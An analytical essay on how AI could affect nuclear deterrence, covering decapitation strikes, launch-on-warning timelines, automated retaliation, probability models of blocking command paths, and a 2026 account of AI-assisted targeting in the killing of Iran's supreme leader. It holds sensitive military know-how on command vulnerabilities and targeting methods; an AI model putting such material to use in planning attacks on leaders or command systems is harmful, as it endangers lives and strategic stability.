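# Decapitation strikes, launch on warning and automated nuclear retaliation: how AI could affect the stability of deterrence

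## Deterrence, decapitation and the kinds of stability

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with nuclear retaliation. It works only if the attacker expects the victim to retaliate even after a surprise attack. A decapitation strike is an attack meant to kill a state's leaders, or to cut their links to the nuclear forces, before they can order that retaliation. To guard against this, some nuclear-armed states plan to launch as soon as sensors report incoming missiles. Some have given officers authority to fire if the leadership is dead or out of reach, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, to pass launch orders after an attack on the leadership. A defender could use artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up warning and decisions, or to carry out a launch without a person, and an attacker could use it to find missiles and command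 posts.

### What retaliation requires

Deterrence is one form of coercion. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) distinguishes it from compellence, which aims to make a rival act rather than keep it from acting. The paper also distinguishes threats of punishment, which are threats to hurt the attacker, from threats of denial, which are threats to make the attack fail. Nuclear retaliation is mainly punishment. It would come too late to undo the first attack, so most of its value is that expecting it can discourage an attacker.

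Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that deterrence depends on the force left after an attack, because a single old atomic bomb could destroy a great many jets and missiles on the ground. Many Western writers in the 1950s assumed instead that two nuclear arsenals would cancel each other out more or less automatically. Wohlstetter took up a journalist's example in which ten American bombers with ten hydrogen bombs faced ten thousand Soviet missiles. Even if the bombers were dispersed and in very strong shelters, he estimated that each had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack is now called second-strike capability.

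Wohlstetter listed six things a second-strike force must do: operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, "make and communicate the decision to retaliate", reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its targets. The Defense Post (2024) judges that Minuteman missiles and Polaris submarines, which the United States deployed from 1960 onwards, quickly made his worry about vulnerable forces outdated. Those weapons helped the force survive an attack, but they did much less to protect the ability to make and communicate the decision to retaliate, which is what decapitation strikes attack.

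Retaliation therefore needs three things to survive: weapons, someone with authority to order their use, and a link between them. A rough formula shows why a state cannot make up for a weak command system by buying more weapons. Let *W* be the chance that enough weapons survive, *A* the chance that someone with authority survives, and *L* the chance that the link still works. Then

P(retaliation) = *W* × *A* × *L*

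With invented values of 0.95 for *W*, 0.5 for *A* and 0.6 for *L*, the chance of retaliation is 0.285. More submarines might raise *W* to 0.99, but that would increase the chance only to 0.297, whereas raising *A* to 0.9 by better protecting the leadership would increase it to 0.513. The formula treats the three as independent, which may understate the defender's chances. If leaders and their communications tend to be lost in the same strikes, they also tend to survive together. With *A* at 0.5 and *L* at 0.6, the chance that both survive is 0.3 under independence but could be as high as 0.5. Even then, the chance of retaliation cannot exceed the smallest of the three values, however many weapons the state buys.

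The equipment and people behind *A* and *L* make up nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US general, distinguishes the president's exercise of authority over nuclear forces (NC2) from the means of exercising it (NC3), which include facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people. NC3's functions include planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. Carnegie Endowment (2019) compares the command system to a nervous system, without which submarines, bombers and land-based missiles could be paralysed.

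Much of the literature on nuclear strategy assumes that a secure second strike is easy to obtain. Arceneaux (2023) objects in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that weaknesses in command undermine this assumption. Blair (2020), a former Minuteman launch officer, writes in *Loose cannons* that US missile submarines could endure for days, weeks or months after a first strike, while the US command network would probably collapse within minutes or hours. This is one expert's assessment of a highly classified system that has never been tested in a nuclear war.

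### Strategic stability

Strategic stability has no agreed definition. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports three uses of the term that Edward Warner, a US representative at the New START arms talks, identified. In the narrowest use, it means that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their nuclear forces. A broader use requires that nuclear-armed states not fight each other at all, which even a border war with rifles and artillery would violate. The broadest requires peaceful and harmonious relations across a region or the world, which a long diplomatic feud would rule out. American officials mostly keep to the narrow use, while Russian officials often use the term more broadly. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) notes that the narrow use stays close to a joint Soviet-American statement on future arms talks.

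The narrow sense has two parts. Crisis stability concerns whether fear during a confrontation pushes either side to strike first. Suppose each of two states could destroy most of the other's missiles by firing first. Neither wants a war, but each has reason to worry that the other will fire out of the same worry. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". A state that fears an attack can also respond without launching. On 18 October 1969, during a border crisis with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack and put China's nuclear forces on alert. An alert makes forces harder to destroy, but it can also look like preparation for an attack.

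Arms-race stability concerns the same fear over months and years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. Acton counts this among the reasons Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba. A state that fears decapitation may likewise build more missiles or deploy new command systems, and its rival may read either step as preparation to attack.

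Acton prefers a stricter definition of crisis stability, which counts first use as instability only when it is driven by fear that the other side is about to strike. Warner's definition would also count a state's use of a nuclear weapon to halt an invasion. Boulanin (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, borrows a third definition from the analyst Pavel Podvig, in which stability means that countries are confident that no adversary can undermine their nuclear deterrent by nuclear, conventional or cyber means. This definition fits decapitation well, because a state can lose that confidence without losing any warheads.

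Some strategists reject the concept entirely. Stephen Prowse and Wohlstetter complained in 1988 that it rests on a mistaken belief that countries attack mainly because they misunderstand each other's intentions. Acton agrees that politics causes wars, but replies that the concept never claimed otherwise. He argues that once a crisis has become severe, for whatever reason, it is better that nobody feels pressed to fire first. He also warns against judging crisis stability by hardware alone. Cold War models used the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles to calculate who would gain from striking first, but left out emotion, bad advice and misperception because they were hard to quantify.

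Preparations that strengthen deterrence by convincing a rival that retaliation is certain may weaken crisis stability by making an unwanted launch more likely. *Contemplating Strategic Stability*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes this as the dilemma that Washington and Moscow wrestled with for more than half a century. A state's plans for when to launch its weapons reflect how it responds to this dilemma.

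### Four postures, from earliest to latest

Pre-emption means firing first in the belief that an enemy attack is coming. It lets the state act before a first strike can hit its leaders and weapons, and counterforce targeting (aiming at the enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities) may reduce the damage the enemy can do. But if the belief is wrong, the state has started a nuclear war. Pre-emption also gives the rival the same reason to fire first. According to Acton, Soviet planning in the 1960s relied exclusively on pre-emption, partly because Moscow was convinced that Washington planned to do the same.

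Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before its warheads arrive. Some writers use "launch under attack" to mean the same thing, or a version that requires firmer evidence. Launch on warning lets a state fire its silo-based missiles before they can be destroyed, and lets its leaders give the order while they are still alive and able to reach their forces. But the leaders must decide within minutes, on a warning that may be false. The posture also offers little protection against the most dangerous kind of decapitation strike because, as Blair points out, cruise missiles fired from US coastal waters might reach Washington with no warning.

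Ride-out means absorbing the attack and retaliating with what survives. Leaders need not rely on sensor reports alone, because nuclear explosions on their own territory confirm the attack. They may also gain time to learn who attacked and to choose a limited reply. The risk is that nobody who can order retaliation will be left. Blair recalls that war games during his time as a missile officer were run as if communications would keep working, which he and his fellow officers did not believe.

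The last posture arranges for retaliation after the leaders are gone. A state can rely on pre-delegation, which gives officers advance authority to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, or on automated retaliation, in which a machine launches when preset conditions are met, without a further human decision. Either arrangement removes much of what an attacker could gain by killing the leadership, but either can also lead to a launch the leader would not have wanted. Officers may read their authority broadly. Feaver and Geers recount in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that US Air Force General Curtis LeMay told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would strike Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack, which would have turned authority to retaliate into pre-emption. A machine would not stretch its authority in this way,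 but it would carry out a badly written rule exactly as written.

These postures interact, and a state may plan for several at once. *Loose cannons* credits pre-delegation with relieving some of the pressure on American presidents to launch on warning, since a president who trusts that retaliation will follow his death has less reason to fire before the warheads land. The case for automated retaliation uses the same reasoning. But *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that states whose nuclear forces or command links come under new threats may turn to launch on warning, put more weight on pre-emption and delegate authority at the same time.

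### The always/never dilemma

Each of these choices faces what specialists call the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons should always launch when ordered and never launch without proper authorisation, but measures that serve one goal tend to undermine the other. If a leader pre-delegates authority, in Arceneaux's example, forces can respond faster, but fewer people can stop a mistake from leading to a launch. If the leader instead adds layers of approval, an unwanted launch becomes less likely, but the forces become easier to pre-empt or decapitate.

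The conflict also affects the hardware. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a crew from using a weapon without a code from their superiors. If the officer who is meant to act after the leaders die lacks the codes, the arrangement fails just when the state needs it. Feaver and Geers observe that an officer who has the codes can also make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone further down the chain of command. They add a third demand, civilian control, which may also conflict with the wish to respond at once.

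Someone other than the leader must eventually fire the weapons, so Arceneaux classifies states by when they give the military the ability to do so. Under delegative control, the military has this ability in peacetime. Under conditional control, it gains the ability early in a crisis, and under assertive control, it gains it only late in a crisis. He finds assertive control safest for crisis stability, but it increases the risk that a state will be unable to answer a first strike. In his 2023 assessment, Russia and North Korea use conditional control and China uses assertive control.

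The usual wording of the dilemma does not cover an authorized launch based on wrong information. If a president orders a launch because of a false alarm, the order is valid, and the forces that obey it have satisfied both "always" and "never". Locks and codes guard against unauthorized use, but they do not stop an authorized person, or a correctly functioning machine, from acting on wrong information.

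### Four degrees of automation

Public debate about AI and nuclear launch fails to distinguish between arrangements that leave very different decisions to people. Suppose satellites detect heat plumes that may come from thirty missiles.

Software that sifts warning data would compare the plumes with those of known launches, discard reflections and give officers an estimate of how likely an attack is. People would still judge the warning and decide what to do. Much of this is old. According to Boulanin, Soviet and American planners were interested in automating warning and command as early as the 1960s. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's early-warning systems as already semi-automated, and AI as a possible way to improve how they process, verify and present information.

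Software that recommends options would also rank responses, perhaps with an estimate of deaths and surviving forces for each. A human would remain in the loop, in the sense that no launch could happen unless the leader decided on it at the time, but the software would shape what the leader sees. People under time pressure may also accept its output without checking it enough, a tendency known as automation bias.

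When a machine executes a response chosen in advance, the leader still makes the decision, but makes it earlier. The leader might order that a particular set of missiles fire if nuclear explosions hit the capital and every command link then stays silent for a set time. Once those conditions are met, the missiles fire without further human approval. A machine that chooses the response would itself decide whether the thirty plumes justify retaliation, against whom and on what scale.

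Schwartz and Horowitz define automated nuclear use as a system that, once switched on, could launch without further human intervention. Their definition covers both systems that carry out a preset response and systems that choose one, but only the second kind needs anything like AI. A preset response can run on sensors, a timer and simple logic that engineers had decades ago, though AI might help the system tell a nuclear explosion from an earthquake. These categories are easily confused. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet Dead Hand as a precedent for automated launch decisions while discussing delegation to AI, but according to Schwartz and Horowitz, that system passed authority to an official in a bunker, who still had to act.

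These distinctions also matter for diplomacy. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents endorsed the principle that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University is concerned that the two countries could use identical language about human control to justify different levels of machine autonomy. A government with a preset retaliation system could claim to honour the principle because a person wrote the rule and switched the system on, while critics could answer that no person would decide whether to launch when an attack came.

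## How a launch-on-warning decision is made and how long it takes

Launch on warning matters most for missiles in fixed silos, because an attacker knows where the silos are. The United States could fire up to 400 such missiles. To launch them before enemy warheads land, officers and the president must detect an attack, judge whether it is real, choose a response and send an order. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, puts the flight time of an incoming missile at 30 minutes from the other side of the planet and 15 minutes from a submarine stationed closer.

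### From the first infrared signal to the launch order

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the US procedure minute by minute for a missile fired from Russia. Its times are an informed reconstruction, because much of the procedure is classified.

About one minute after a missile is launched, a US satellite detects the heat of its exhaust. The rocket motor burns for only four to seven minutes. The satellite sends its data to warning teams at the Pentagon, at Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, and at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. By minute four, the teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and try to connect the main advisers between minutes four and nine. The head of Strategic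 Command then takes about a minute to describe the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, mainly civilian deaths in Russia.

Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight between minutes 10 and 15. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, lists radar sites in Alaska, Greenland and Britain that cover the shortest routes over the Arctic. Satellites measure heat and radars measure reflected radio waves, so sunlight that triggers a false satellite alarm should not produce a matching radar track. Specialists call this use of two different physical measurements dual phenomenology. But in Blair's timeline, the president has already been briefed when the radars begin to report at minute 10, and must decide by minute 17. If the radars confirm the attack only at minute 15, the president has only satellite evidence for the first five of those seven minutes.

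The discussion takes place in a series of secure conference calls. According to Hays, participants first assess the warning, then hold a missile attack conference to coordinate a response, and finally oversee the sending of orders. Jimmy Carter became the first president to join a drill of these calls on 6 October 1977, when he dialled into a missile attack conference about a simulated surprise strike. The National Security Archive's *Ivory Item* (2024) reports that he may have authorised a retaliatory launch in the exercise. Blair writes that in exercises and real incidents over the decade before 2018, sometimes no advisers joined the call in time, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

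The president decides alone. Advisers can object but have no vote, and the defense secretary does not have to confirm the order. An officer could refuse an order as unlawful, but the Pentagon normally transmits it directly to the launch crews, so senior commanders would have little chance to stop it. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), calls for a law requiring the president to consult congressional leaders before using nuclear weapons first, with exceptions for cases such as a truly imminent nuclear attack. A launch on warning would probably fall under that exception, so the law would not change how the most hurried decision is made.

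Once the president chooses an option, the Pentagon war room checks the president's identity with a code and sends an order shorter than a social media post. The order contains the war plan, the launch time, the codes that unlock the weapons and a code that must match one in the launch crews' safes. Missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, and nobody can call them back. The first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30. US submarines can survive the attack, so they would begin firing later, at about minute 35.

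### The minutes left for a decision

The table's middle column breaks down the time using Blair's 2019 timeline. The right-hand column applies his shortest figures to a submarine-launched missile. These include a 30-second briefing and five minutes from the president's order to the last silo launch.

| Step | Land-based missile, 30 minutes | Submarine missile, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the launch and report confidence | 4 | 4 |
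| Notify the president and connect advisers | 5 | 5 |
| Brief the president | 1 | 0.5 |
| Confirm the president's identity and send the order | 3 | 5 for this and the next two steps |
| Crews check the order and unlock the missiles | 2 | |
| Fire the silo missiles | 5 | |
| **Total before any time to think** | **20** | **14.5** |
| **Left for the decision** | **7 to 10** | **0.5** |

The president has 10 minutes to decide if the first warheads land at minute 30, and seven if they land at minute 27. With the slower procedure in the middle column, the United States could not launch all its silo-based missiles before a 15-minute missile arrived, even if the president decided instantly. That shortfall would matter less if the submarine missiles hit only Washington while slower missiles flew towards the silos, because there would be more time to launch from the silos, though the president might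 not have any longer to give the order.

Other published estimates vary. The Japan Times (2017) quotes Blair as giving the president at most 10 minutes, and his 2018 article gives six minutes or less in some high-threat situations. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis estimates that two or three minutes remain at best, after subtracting the time needed to establish that an attack is under way and to launch the missiles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group, gives an upper limit of 30 minutes for the whole process. It puts the launch procedure at two minutes for silo missiles and 12 for submarine missiles, which leaves 28 and 18 minutes for everything before it, including warning and briefing. Most of these numbers come from Blair and Lewis, so their rough agreement that the time is very short is weaker evidence than several independent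 measurements would be.

In the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration stated that the president would have sufficient time to gather information, and that the most plausible scenarios would allow full deliberation. Blair's account may differ because his timeline describes a large surprise attack on the silos. A limited strike, or an attack after weeks of crisis, would put less pressure on the president to fire at once.

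### Capability and policy

A government may be able to launch on warning without planning to do so. The Biden administration kept the ability to launch during an attack but stated that the United States "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy" for a credible response. It said US forces could withstand a first attack. It also promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decision, and the head of Strategic Command repeated that promise to the Senate in March 2025.

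Critics doubt that the distinction would hold in practice. General Lee Butler, a former commander of US strategic forces whom Blair quotes, said that official policy assumed the country could absorb the first attack, but that "at the operational level it was never accepted". Planners instead built a procedure that pushed the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Blair calls this "jamming" the president, and found that it continued in exercises after Barack Obama ordered the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning. In *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*, Lewis (2007) finds the phrase "hair trigger" unhelpful and notes that US policy is not to rely on launch on warning, but he shares Blair's concern about how commanders would perform under great stress.

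National Security Archive (2019) recounts an old debate over launch on warning. The physicist Richard Garwin saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later an official in the Reagan administration, attacked it in the Washington Post. Hays writes that US plans contain elements of launching on warning, launching after the first explosions and riding out the attack, and that officials deliberately leave rivals unsure which to expect. This uncertainty may discourage an attacker, but it also means Russia cannot assume the United States would wait.

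Pavel Podvig argues that Moscow plans mainly to ride out an attack. In a 2019 post on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, he drew on notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission since the 1960s. Russian terminology distinguishes three options: launch on warning, launch after the first explosions while other warheads are still on their way, and ride-out, which means absorbing the attack before retaliating. Western writers often treat the middle option as launch on warning, which Podvig thinks is a mistake. According to Khromov, the Soviet Union never relied on launching before impact. It added the middle option in the 1980s, after a costly programme to harden missiles so they could fly through the effects of nuclear explosions.

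Geography helps to explain this choice. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union could not count on two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack in time, so its designers assumed that leaders might have no time to decide before the first warheads landed. After a warning, leaders could issue a "preliminary command", which made a launch physically possible and authorised the military to retaliate if set conditions were met, including confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. A false warning could therefore raise readiness without leading directly to a launch. As Podvig understands it, the Soviet leader also lacked sole authority, unlike the American president.

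The evidence on Russia's present posture is weaker. Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) notes that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia explicitly declared a ride-out strategy, and Podvig concedes that President Putin once described something that looked like launch on warning. Podvig wrote in 2019 that outsiders did not really know whether Russia had the option. His *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) maintains that, by all indications, Russia still uses the Soviet approach. The case rests on a well-placed insider's account and the design of the Soviet system, but a Russian leader could change the policy regardless.

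China appears to be moving towards launch on warning, which Chinese military writers call early-warning counterstrike. The US Defense Department has reported for several years that China is working towards this capability. New satellites, radars and silos would provide it, but they do not show that China's leaders would fire on a warning alone. Launch on warning would also be hard to combine with China's tight central control of its weapons, because crews can launch within minutes only if they have usable weapons and codes close at hand.

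India and Pakistan have far less time because they are neighbours. A simple formula gives a rough flight time for a ballistic missile over short distances:

*t* = √(2*R* tan *θ* / *g*)

Here *R* is the distance, *θ* is the launch angle and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance, the curve of the Earth and the minute or so in which the motor burns. New Delhi and Islamabad are about 700 km apart, so a missile launched at 45 degrees, the angle that needs the least speed, would take about 6.3 minutes to fly between them. Under Blair's version of the American procedure, staff would still be connecting the president's advisers when the warhead landed. India and Pakistan could not copy that procedure and expect their leaders to make a considered decision.

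### Do new weapons shorten the warning?

Attack-time compression is the claim that new weapons leave leaders too little time to detect an attack, decide and order a response. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, use this claim to argue for an AI-based system that could order retaliation itself. They write that warning time has fallen from hours for Soviet bombers to about 30 minutes for land-based missiles and 15 for submarine-launched missiles, and they expect hypersonic and stealthy weapons to reduce it further. O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, argues in a reply, *Whither Skynet?*, that the new Russian weapons don't change much. Speed, stealth and distance affect warning in different ways, so the disagreement is easier to judge one weapon at a time.

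Hypersonic glide vehicles such as Russia's Avangard are launched on a ballistic missile and then glide through the upper atmosphere. Infrared satellites can detect the launch as they would any other. O'Brien notes that over a long path a glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it arrives later. But its route is hard to predict, as Lowther and McGiffin say, and it flies low, so radar detects it later. At a height of 50 km, the curve of the Earth hides it from a ground radar until it is about 800 km away, or roughly two minutes from passing overhead at 6 km a second. The same radar could detect a ballistic warhead 1,000 km up from more than 3,000 km away. An intercontinental glide vehicle therefore does not shorten the total flight time, but the president may have to spend more of that time without radar evidence.

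Lowther and McGiffin quote an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who said that hypersonic cruise missiles, which are powered all the way to the target, might take six minutes from launch to impact. At five times the speed of sound, or about 1.5 km a second at high altitude, a missile covers roughly 540 km in that time, so an attacker would have to launch from within that distance. A ship or submarine off the US east coast could reach Washington, but even the nearest US silos are some 900 km from the open Pacific, a flight of about 10 minutes. These missiles could therefore shorten warning sharply for a capital near the sea, but less for forces inland.

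Stealthy subsonic cruise missiles are slow but hard to detect. They have small launch plumes, fly low and can take roundabout routes, and quiet submarines could fire them from off the US coast. Blair warns that they threaten Washington. O'Brien agrees, but replies that they have done so for decades. A faster decision procedure would not help, because it can start only after somebody notices the attack. These missiles also could not easily disarm the United States. At 250 metres a second, a missile needs an hour to cover 900 km, so explosions in the capital could alert the silo crews long before missiles from the same submarine reached the silos. The crews could then launch in time if someone was still able to give the order.

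Submarine-launched ballistic missiles on low trajectories are the clearest case of a real reduction in warning time. By the formula above, a missile fired at 45 degrees from 2,000 km away takes about 10.6 minutes to arrive, while one fired at 20 degrees takes about 6.4. The lower trajectory requires a speed of roughly 5.5 km a second instead of 4.4, which a missile built for intercontinental range can reach. The flatter path takes the warhead through more air and tends to make it less accurate, which matters more against hardened silos than against a city. This threat also dates from the Cold War, and the submarine must first approach the coast undetected.

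Two other unusual weapons also threaten warning less than they appear to. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could attack ports and coastal cities but could not reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska, and submarines already at sea would survive a strike on their bases. China tested a fractional orbital bombardment system in 2021, which sends a weapon partway around the Earth so it can approach from an unexpected direction. Hays warns that the United States has closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia. A weapon coming from the south would take a longer route and its launch would still produce detectable heat, but radar might not confirm the attack.

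The evidence therefore supports only part of the compression claim. Weapons launched close to the coast can leave a president in Washington almost no time, or no warning at all, but none has been shown to be able to destroy both the silos and the submarines at sea. The articles by O'Brien and by Lowther and McGiffin are commentaries rather than engineering studies, and the calculations here are rough, but they suggest that the threat to the leadership is much greater than the threat to the whole arsenal.

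### What AI could speed up

Software could save some time between the satellite's first detection and the warning teams' report. Agahi describes a 2024 Northrop Grumman project that used machine learning to reduce false missile tracks by analysing an object's speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find links analysts might miss. Software might also help staff connect a conference, prepare a briefing or format an order, although much of this could be automated without AI.

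Other steps depend on physics or on deliberate safeguards. AI cannot make radar detect missiles below the horizon, wake a president instantly, or make missiles leave their silos faster than their pre-programmed five-minute sequence allows. Two crew members could stop checking each other's actions, but that would remove a protection against an unauthorised launch. Faster warning is supposed to preserve the president's time to think, so that step should not be shortened.

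Suppose, using invented figures, that AI cut the initial assessment from four minutes to two, the time to reach the president and advisers from five minutes to three, and the preparation of the order by one minute. In Blair's timeline, the five minutes saved would give the president 12 minutes instead of seven to decide on a response to a land-based attack, and 5.5 minutes instead of 30 seconds in the submarine case. This would be a large gain for the president, but it would not help against a cruise missile that no sensor had detected.

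The time AI saves also depends on whether officers trust its conclusions. Hays explains that the satellites now likely to give the first warning are strictly certified for nuclear command, but newer networks of smaller satellites may supply data that is not. If an AI system combines the two, officers may spend the minutes it saved asking how it reached its conclusion. They may also simply accept the conclusion, and Podvig warns that people who act automatically may provide little protection even when they are formally in the loop. He worries most about automation in the assessment of warning data. Shanahan found no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, although he expected its use in connected systems to spread.

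AI could provide much more time if it predicted an attack before launch. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the US military is adding AI to systems meant to do this, as part of what officers call "left of launch" operations. Such a prediction might come hours ahead, but satellites would have no missile exhaust to detect and radars would have no warheads to track. Blair had already noticed that warning procedures were starting earlier and on less certain evidence to relieve the pressure on the president. Firing on a prediction would be pre-emption rather than launch on warning.

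## What a decapitation strike must destroy, and how AI could change its chances

A missile fired from near the US coast might kill the president before any warning arrived. That alone would not prevent retaliation, because other people could give the order and there are several ways to send it to the forces. A decapitation strike has to stop all of these people from getting an order through by any route, probably within minutes.

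### Leaders, command posts and links

When a US president dies, the authority to use nuclear weapons passes to the vice president and then down a line of successors set by Congress. A successor can order retaliation only if they know that the authority is now theirs, can reach the military and can prove their identity. Isolating a successor may therefore work as well as killing one. But the attacker must kill or isolate every successor, including any who are away from the capital that day.

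Fixed command posts, such as the Pentagon war room and the bunker at Raven Rock in Pennsylvania, have large staffs and many communication lines. Their locations are public, so an attacker can aim at them in advance. Mobile posts are harder to hit. The United States keeps E-4B aircraft from which a president could direct a war, and E-6B aircraft whose crews can relay orders to submarines and send launch commands to missile silos. These aircraft are easy targets on a runway, but once they are airborne an attacker would have to track them continuously.

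Launch orders can travel to the forces by cable, satellite and radio on several frequencies. An attacker who jammed the satellites and cut the cables would still have to stop the very-low-frequency radio that reaches submarines just below the surface. The order also doesn't have to reach every weapon, since one missile submarine could destroy many cities.

Experts disagree about how well this network would survive. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the United States has redundancy even against a decapitation strike and has planned extensively for one. Blair expected the network to collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike. Both could be right, because a network that fails after an hour can still carry a launch order in its first ten minutes.

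### Counting the paths

A simple model shows why redundancy matters. Call each complete route for an order a path: a living person with authority, a place to give the order from and a working link to some of the forces. Suppose there are *n* paths, and the strike blocks each one with probability *b*, independently of the others. The strike prevents retaliation only if it blocks all of them:

P(no order gets through) = *b*ⁿ

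If *b* is 0.9, the attacker has a 90% chance of blocking any given path but only a 12% chance of blocking all 20. That second figure is very sensitive to *b*. If better intelligence raised *b* to 0.95, the chance of blocking all 20 paths would triple to 36%, and the defender would need about 41 paths to bring it back down to 12%.

The calculation fails if the paths share a weakness. Twenty radio stations may depend on one computer network, or twenty bunkers may wait for a single successor. Let *s* be the chance that the attacker finds and exploits a weakness that blocks every path at once. The strike's chance of success is then

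P(no order gets through) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*b*ⁿ

The table compares these cases, using invented values throughout.

| Number of paths | Independent, *b* = 0.9 | Independent, *b* = 0.95 | *b* = 0.9, with a 20% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 67% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 48% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 30% |

In the last column, the attacker's chance never falls below 20%, however many paths the defender adds. A defender in that position gains more by removing the shared weakness, for example by sending a second successor out of the capital, than by building more radio stations.

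An attacker would also need far better odds than any in the table. Even a strike with a 99% chance of success would carry a 1% risk of nuclear retaliation by surviving forces.

### Cold War fears of decapitation

Soviet leaders had documented reasons to fear such an attack. Presidential Directive 59, which Jimmy Carter signed in July 1980, included Soviet military command and communications among the targets for US nuclear planning. US war plans of the period also had a separate target category for political and military leaders. American officials presented this as a way to deter rulers who might value their own survival and control more than their cities. Planners recognised that if these leaders were killed, nobody would be left to order Soviet forces to stop, so US plans included options to spare the leadership at first.

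The Pershing II missile made the threat seem more immediate. The United States began deploying it in West Germany in late 1983 and eventually stationed 108 there. It was accurate enough to threaten bunkers, and the flight-time formula in the previous section gives about 10 minutes over its published range of roughly 1,800 km. Because Moscow is about 2,000 km from the bases, US officials maintained that the missile could not reach it, but Soviet officials believed it could. Even with the published range, it could have hit command posts and radars in the western Soviet Union. The two governments agreed in 1987 to eliminate it under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

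The evidence that Soviet leaders feared a surprise decapitation strike is stronger than the evidence that the United States planned one. From 1981 the KGB ran an operation called RYaN to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The American documents show that the United States planned to strike the Soviet command system in a nuclear war, but not that it had decided to start a war that way. The Pershing IIs could not have disarmed the Soviet Union on their own, because most of its silos were out of range and its submarines could fire from the sea.

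### The killing of Iran's leaders

On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States opened a war against Iran by killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Liptak, Treene and colleagues (2026), in *CIA closely watched Khamenei for months before fatal strikes in Iran*, describe months of surveillance of where he lived, whom he met and how he communicated. The two governments then learned that he and other senior officials would meet that Saturday morning at three separate sites within one government compound in Tehran. In the model's terms, this put people who might have commanded independently in the same place. The two governments moved the planned attack from night to day, and Israeli aircraft hit all three sites at once. The defence minister, the army chief of staff and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's elite military force, also died on the first day, according to The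 National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'* (2026).

Israel had not had this opportunity during its 12-day war with Iran in June 2025. Its defence minister said Khamenei had probably gone into an underground bunker and stopped communicating.

Israel relied heavily on computers to find targets. Shalev and Diamond (2026), in *Hacked traffic cameras and US intelligence*, quote an Israeli source who called the system an AI-powered "target production machine". The system combined video from hacked traffic cameras with intercepted communications, satellite images and reports from spies, and produced a 14-digit map coordinate. People still had to validate its recommendations. Hindustan Times' *How Israel used Iranian traffic cameras to track, kill Supreme Leader Khamenei* relays a Financial Times report that algorithms assembled bodyguards' addresses, working hours and commuting routes, and identified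 which officials each one usually protected. Israel also disrupted about a dozen mobile phone towers near the compound so anyone calling to warn the guards would hear a busy signal.

The American side used the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform built on Palantir software. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, also had some role. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *مقتل خامنئي؟* cites Wall Street Journal and Axios reports that US Central Command used Claude for intelligence work. It adds that the model analysed movements inside the compound and simulated thousands of versions of the strike, but no other account corroborates those details. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reports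 that Anthropic's chief executive did not know what part Claude had played in another strike, which killed 120 children.

AI helped sort intelligence and prepare targets, but the public evidence does not show that the attack on Khamenei would have failed without it. Most of the details come from unnamed officials of the governments that carried out the attack, who had reason to make their abilities look impressive. Spies, hacked cameras and a badly chosen meeting may have mattered more than AI.

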